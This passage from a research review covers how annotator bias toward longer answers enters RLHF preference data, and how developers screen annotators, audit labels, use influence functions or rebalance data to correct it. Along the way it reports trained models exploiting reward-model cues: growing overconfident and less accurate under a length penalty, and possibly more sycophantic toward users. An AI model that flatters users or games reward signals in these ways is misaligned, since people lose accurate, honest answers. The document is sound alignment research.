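Frame-of-reference training has the stronger record. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, two meta-analyses found that it improved accuracy by 0.50 and 0.83 standard deviations, which would make the average trained rater more accurate than about 69% or 80% of untrained raters. These figures may be too high because many of the studies lacked a demanding control group. *Rater training*, a study designed to correct this weakness, found that repeated practice ratings still improved accuracy.

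Warning people about their biases seems to do much less. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* (Pulakos, 1984) summarises earlier experiments in which error training reduced common rating errors but had "virtually no effect on rating accuracy". Some studies cited by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found that such training made ratings less accurate. In their own experiment with 85 students, those who learned about biases did better on a quiz about them, but only the group that received every kind of training rated an employee's work more like the experts did. Each group had fewer than 20 people.

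An annotator who has heard that long answers are overrated could start to mark down good long answers, as some newer reward models do. Reducing the visible sign of a bias doesn't guarantee better judgement. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, an analysis of ten studies, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between accuracy and standard measures of rater error, such as leniency. If training narrows the gap between an annotator's accuracy on aligned pairs and on conflict pairs, the developer should check that accuracy on conflict pairs rose, since the gap also narrows when accuracy on aligned pairs falls.

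Pulakos's experiment suggests that practice should closely match the real task. She randomly assigned 144 students to six groups, who watched videos of managers talking with a difficult employee. Some students judged how well the manager performed, and others counted how often certain behaviours occurred. Before this, they spent an hour and a half on training in judging, training in counting, or an unrelated exercise. Both kinds of training made the judgements more accurate, but training in judging worked better. Only training in counting made the counts more accurate.

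For preference labels, matching the task means comparing pairs of answers. *Teaching raters to see*, an article about training examiners in the health professions, describes the usual steps: comparing good and poor examples, making practice ratings, getting feedback and discussing the reasons. An annotator could judge a conflict pair and then see where the longer answer went wrong and what its extra text added. The practice set should also include pairs in which the longer answer is better, so annotators don't just learn to pick the shorter one. The developer then needs to retest annotators with new questions, because they could improve on the old ones by remembering them.

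It is unclear how long the effects of such training last. The review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* links short, structured sessions with more accurate scoring, but none of the studies it included tested refresher training.

Annotators who can't check the answers need time, search tools and reliable sources more than training. A tool that finds sources is safer than an AI assistant that recommends which answer to choose. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelled the topics in transcripts with and without suggestions from a language model. Their labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time without suggestions and 71.5% of the time with them. Some of this increase may have come from good suggestions, but the researchers conclude that the experts had become anchored to the model's answers. An assistant biased towards long answers could pass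 that bias on to every annotator who uses it.

Rejecting annotators makes sense when they still do badly on conflict pairs after practice, with good tools and in a subject they know. But rejecting them changes whose judgements the data contains, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that this can reverse majority verdicts. A crossed test could have a similar effect if, for example, people working in a second language rely more on length because checking takes them longer. One way to limit this is to use the test only to assign factual comparisons, and to let people who fail it continue with questions of taste or values.

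All this advice rests on indirect evidence. Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the biases of online workers, but have mostly not tested them on preference data. A proposal in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) describes exercises before, during and after annotation, and calls for experiments to test them. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju measured bias by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with the labels they gave. That method suits political opinions, but few people could report an opinion about long answers. No published trial appears to have measured whether screening or training annotators against these preferences improves the reward model trained on their labels.

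### What a passing score doesn't guarantee

Candidates may pass because they know how the test works. Online workers share advice, and once a few notice that long, confident answers are often wrong, others can prepare. The simplest tip, "choose the shorter answer", fails because the correct answer is longer in half the pairs. Memorised answers are a more serious problem, so the developer needs a large stock of questions and should replace them regularly.

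People may also work more carefully when they suspect a test. They might look up every answer during screening, then rely on length once they have the job and can earn more by working faster. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the related possibility that a person's judgements shift with the conditions they work under. A single test on the first day can't detect either change. The developer could repeat the shorter test over 1,000 labels by adding two aligned and two conflict pairs to every hundred ordinary items, then compare the result with the person's entry score.

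The test also covers only questions with known answers, while much preference data consists of advice, explanations and creative writing. An annotator who checks dates and calculations carefully may still choose the longer of two essays because it looks more thorough. Expansion and truncation pairs work for open questions too, but a developer still has to decide what counts as filler.

The right length depends on the request, so the instructions should state how much detail each kind of request needs, and the test should follow those instructions. If the job involves judging answers that need full explanations, a test made up of one-line factual questions could screen out people for preferring detail, even though that preference makes them good at the job.

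## Finding and correcting the bias after labels are collected

Developers often have to work with labels from annotators they never screened. They can check the labels for a length preference, find some of the incorrect labels, and train the reward model to depend less on length. These repairs can help if the annotators judged correctness at least some of the time. Otherwise, someone has to label the pairs again.

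### Auditing the labels

The simplest audit measures how often the chosen answer is the longer one, overall and for each annotator. Feedback Forensics, an open-source tool with a web app, reports this share for a dataset, along with the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers. If the dataset records who made each label, users who load it on its own can also select individual annotators.

The tool can also measure cues that are harder to count, such as confident wording. A language model reads each pair and marks which answer shows the cue more, if either does. The tool then calculates the cue's *strength*:

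$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{pairs where the answer with more of the cue won} - \text{pairs where it lost}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) applied this to votes from Chatbot Arena. The strength was 0.16 for being more verbose, 0.10 for making more confident statements, and −0.05 for admitting limitations or uncertainty. If the language model found a difference in verbosity in every pair, a strength of 0.16 means that the more verbose answer won 58 out of 100 pairs and lost 42. Being more factually correct had a strength of only 0.11, but this doesn't show that voters cared less about facts than length, because the two answers may have been equally correct in many pairs.

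Findeis and colleagues also examined MultiPref, in which several annotators judged each pair. The strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's labels. Even at 0.30, the more verbose answer must have won at least 65% of the pairs with a clear winner, more than in most of the datasets described earlier.

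Because the groups judged the same pairs, differences in the answers can't explain why non-experts favoured verbosity more. The experts may have been better at recognising padding, or may have wanted less detail. The comparison also can't show how much of the groups' shared preference for verbosity was justified.

Careful annotators also choose the longer answer more often when it is usually better, so a high share of longer answers does not prove bias. An annotator with 100 labels could also choose the longer answer 60% of the time by chance, because the margin of error is about ten points. The audit is most useful for deciding which annotators should take the crossed test described in the previous section.

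### Tracing errors to individual labels

An audit can reveal a pattern across thousands of labels without showing which ones are wrong. To find suspect labels, a developer can use *influence functions*, which estimate how each label affects the reward model's errors on a small set of trusted pairs. The influence of a label $d$ is

$$I(d) = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d)$$

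Here $\ell(d)$ is the training penalty for label $d$, and its gradient $\nabla \ell(d)$ is the direction in parameter space that increases this penalty fastest. Giving the label slightly more weight moves the parameters in roughly the opposite direction. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training penalty, and its inverse adjusts the movement to account for the other labels. Multiplying by the gradient of the trusted set's penalty, $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$, shows whether the movement would raise or lower that penalty. A label with a large positive influence would raise it, which makes the label suspect.

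In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) made this practical for a reward model with 42 million trainable parameters. They approximated the inverse of $H$ and compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, and the remaining calculation took about 92 seconds.

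One test of the method used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with 6.56% of the labels flipped to favour the longer answer. The trusted set contained 2,629 other pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer. The method rated a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspect than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods.

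That is still too imprecise for automatic repair. To catch 80% of the flipped labels, the method also had to flag about a third of the others. At those rates it would flag about 5,500 labels, of which only one in seven had been flipped. (Some of the rest may have been biased to begin with.)

Min and colleagues then applied the method to Anthropic's original labels, without flipping any. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels. The researchers did the same for sycophancy, using trusted pairs in which people had chosen the less flattering answer. A label counts as wrong in this table if the new judgement favoured the other answer.

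| Labels checked | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 most suspect | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is good evidence that influence functions can find questionable labels in real data, especially for length. But flipping all 100 suspect length labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong, so a developer should use the ranking to decide which labels to recheck. The new judgements are also opinions about helpfulness, so the 33 "wrong" labels among the random sycophancy pairs may partly reflect ordinary disagreement.

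The results depend heavily on the trusted set. Fifty pairs were enough if they came from the same data as the training labels. With 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, the 80% figure fell to 62%. With pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer, it fell to 20%, so the method treated most of the flipped labels as more trustworthy than the unflipped ones.

A trusted set in which the shorter answer always wins has the opposite problem, because it can make correct labels for longer answers look suspect. Min and colleagues flipped the most suspect 9.84% of labels in the data with the injected bias and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% where they had chosen the longer one. Weighted by the size of the two groups, overall accuracy rose only from about 47% to 49%, which is about the same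 as a model trained on the original labels and no better than guessing. The reward model favoured length less, but there is little sign that it had become good at measuring quality. A trusted set with verified answers, half of them aligned pairs and half conflict pairs, would be a better guide.

### Balancing lengths and separating a length term

Other corrections don't change individual labels but try to stop the reward model from learning the length preference. The simplest is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often, ideally at every length difference, so that length alone no longer predicts the labels.

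Balancing doesn't make the remaining labels correct. The earlier annotators with a moderate length preference are right on 90% of aligned pairs and 60% of conflict pairs. If half the pairs are of each kind, 65 of every 100 labels favour the longer answer, and 20 of those 65 are wrong. To balance the data, a developer would randomly discard 30 of the 65. Overall accuracy would rise only from 75% to 77%, and about 31% of the remaining labels for longer answers would still be wrong.

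A method called Odin lets a developer keep all the data by giving the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training strengthens the length output's correlation with the number of tokens and reduces the quality output's. The developer then discards the length output and uses only the quality score.

Bu and colleagues object that both corrections remove length that users want. A request to explain something "like I'm five" may need a fuller answer than a specific question about why garlic tastes spicy. Their method keeps both outputs and adds a third, $g(x)$, which uses the prompt $x$ to decide how much length should count:

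$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + g(x) \cdot r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

They compared the methods on WebGPT, which Singhal and colleagues also used. They then trained a language model with each reward model and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting answers with those of the model trained on the uncorrected reward. Before this training, the language model's answers averaged 198 in length.

| Reward model | Predicts people's choices | Correlation between score and length | Average answer length after training | Wins and losses against uncorrected |
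|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% won, 45% lost |
| Length output discarded (Odin) | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% won, 31% lost |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% won, 28% lost |

The first two corrections reduced accuracy by three to four points. Bu and colleagues found that most of the harm was on pairs they classed as length-sensitive, where the error rate rose from 19% to about 45%. The error rate fell from 64% to less than 40% on those they classed as length-neutral.

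The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence against these corrections than it looks, because Bu and colleagues measured accuracy against the same kind of labels that the corrections were meant to improve. If annotators chose a padded answer because it was long, a reward model that ranked it lower would be marked wrong. Bu and colleagues also classed pairs as length-sensitive or length-neutral by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

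When the bias is strong, testing a reward model on the same annotators' labels can favor the worse model. The annotators described earlier, who strongly preferred length, were right on 60% of pairs and chose the longer answer in 80%. A reward model that always identified the better answer would match only 60% of their labels, while one that always picked the longer answer would match 80%. A fair test therefore needs labels from another source. In the Chinese study described earlier, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels predicted human choices better after those labels were balanced.

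The comparison of trained models is more informative, although GPT-4o may have marked down the very short answers from the model trained on balanced data. The model trained with prompt-dependent length won more often than it lost even though its answers were shorter than the uncorrected model's, so a judge's preference for length can't explain its success. This supports Bu and colleagues' claim that the right length depends on the prompt. But their method learns from the annotators' choices how much length should count, so it could also learn to reward length on the kinds of prompt where annotators were most biased.

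### Adding rewritten pairs

In *counterfactual data augmentation*, a developer has a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate a cue, for example by padding them to add length. The developer pairs each rewrite with the original answer and labels the rewrite as worse. Training the reward model further on these pairs should reduce the cue's effect on the score.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method on the five features they had tested in reward models. Afterward, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the rewritten pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall performance on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

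The correction halved the average gap but removed only about a sixth of the disagreements. A model can prefer the longer version as often as people do, but in different cases. The labelling rule may be part of the problem. People chose the longer version in about a third of the length pairs, so a developer who labels every longer version as worse will create some labels that contradict what people prefer.

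To apply this method to confident wording, a developer must also know which answers are correct, because always labelling the assertive version as worse would teach the reward model to favour hedging even in correct answers.

### When a correction strengthens another bias

Reducing the reward for one cue can make a trained model rely more on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with a small Llama model with three billion parameters and a recent Skywork reward model. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty for length:

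$$\text{new reward} = \text{original reward} - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They trained the model with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each setting. The table compares no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) with the strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$). TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
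|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made answers shorter, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate. Its confidence predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. This is strong evidence that the penalty caused the change.

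Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, since hedges add words and reward models already tend to penalise them. That would explain the rise in confidence, but probably not all of the 15-point fall in accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions didn't change, so a general loss of knowledge seems unlikely. The model may have left out useful reasoning when writing its own answers. The experiment used one small model and a fixed penalty, so the effect could be smaller with a weaker or better-fitted correction.

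A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution on all three. If a developer removes length from the reward, the trained model's averages change by

$$\Delta\text{confidence} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta\text{quality} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

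Here $\beta$ is again the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that model's hedged answers tend to be longer, the first covariance is negative and confidence rises. If its longer answers tend to be better, the second covariance is positive and quality falls.

Both covariances describe the answers of the model the developer is about to train, which can differ from the answers used to test the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score calculated only on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test data stay the same, and changing the starting model makes the correction succeed, strengthen another cue or reduce quality. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

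They also found signs of the problem in published corrections. One method estimates how scores usually rise with length and subtracts that trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But those correlations pool answers to different prompts, while training compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correction left all four newer reward models favouring shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers, quality fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

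Other cues may also be linked to length. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore make models more sycophantic, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of corrections. None reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution, and none measured the trained model's confidence. They recommend testing each correction with at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting models' answers. This can detect a shift to one of the measured cues, but not to an unmeasured one.

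### Repair compared with screening

Both repair and screening require a developer to suspect a particular cue, but they need different information.

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Crossed screening test | Questions with known answers, and access to the annotators |
| Audit | A way to measure the cue, and annotator identities to compare individuals |
| Influence functions | A small trusted set that resembles the training data |
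| Balancing or a separate length term | The length of every answer |
| Rewritten pairs | A way to change only the cue, and a rule for which version should lose |

Screening annotators requires more work before labelling starts, but it can measure whether a person recognises correct answers. Balancing and a separate length term require less work because they don't need an answer key, but without one they can't supply a judgement of correctness that the annotator never made.

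The length-follower, who picks the longer answer 95% of the time, shows why. Suppose the longer answer is better in half the pairs. To make longer and shorter answers win equally often, a developer would have to discard 90% of this person's labels. The remaining 10% would look unbiased, but only half of them would be correct, so they would contain no information about quality. A separate length term wouldn't help either, because this annotator's choices are random once length is accounted for.

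Labels from someone who considers both quality and length are easier to repair. If their choices follow the earlier formula with a quality weight of 1, a developer who knows the length weight can subtract the effect of length and keep the judgement of quality. Estimating the length weight requires some pairs of known quality, which a crossed test provides. A developer who tests annotators but needs to keep them all can still use the test results to correct their labels.

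Min and colleagues simulated a similar repair. They created a non-expert who gave the wrong weight to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then used influence functions and an expert's labels to adjust those weights. The non-expert initially agreed with the expert on about 73% of pairs, and the adjustment raised agreement by 15.8%. But the simulation gave both of them the same correctness ratings, taken from real annotators, so the non-expert already knew how correct each answer was and only had to learn how much weight to give correctness.

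If the original annotators didn't check the facts, someone else has to. Influence functions can reduce the work by suggesting which pairs to recheck first. The people who recheck them need enough time and knowledge to verify the answers, and should also pass the crossed test. Otherwise they may favor the longer answer too and appear to confirm the original label.
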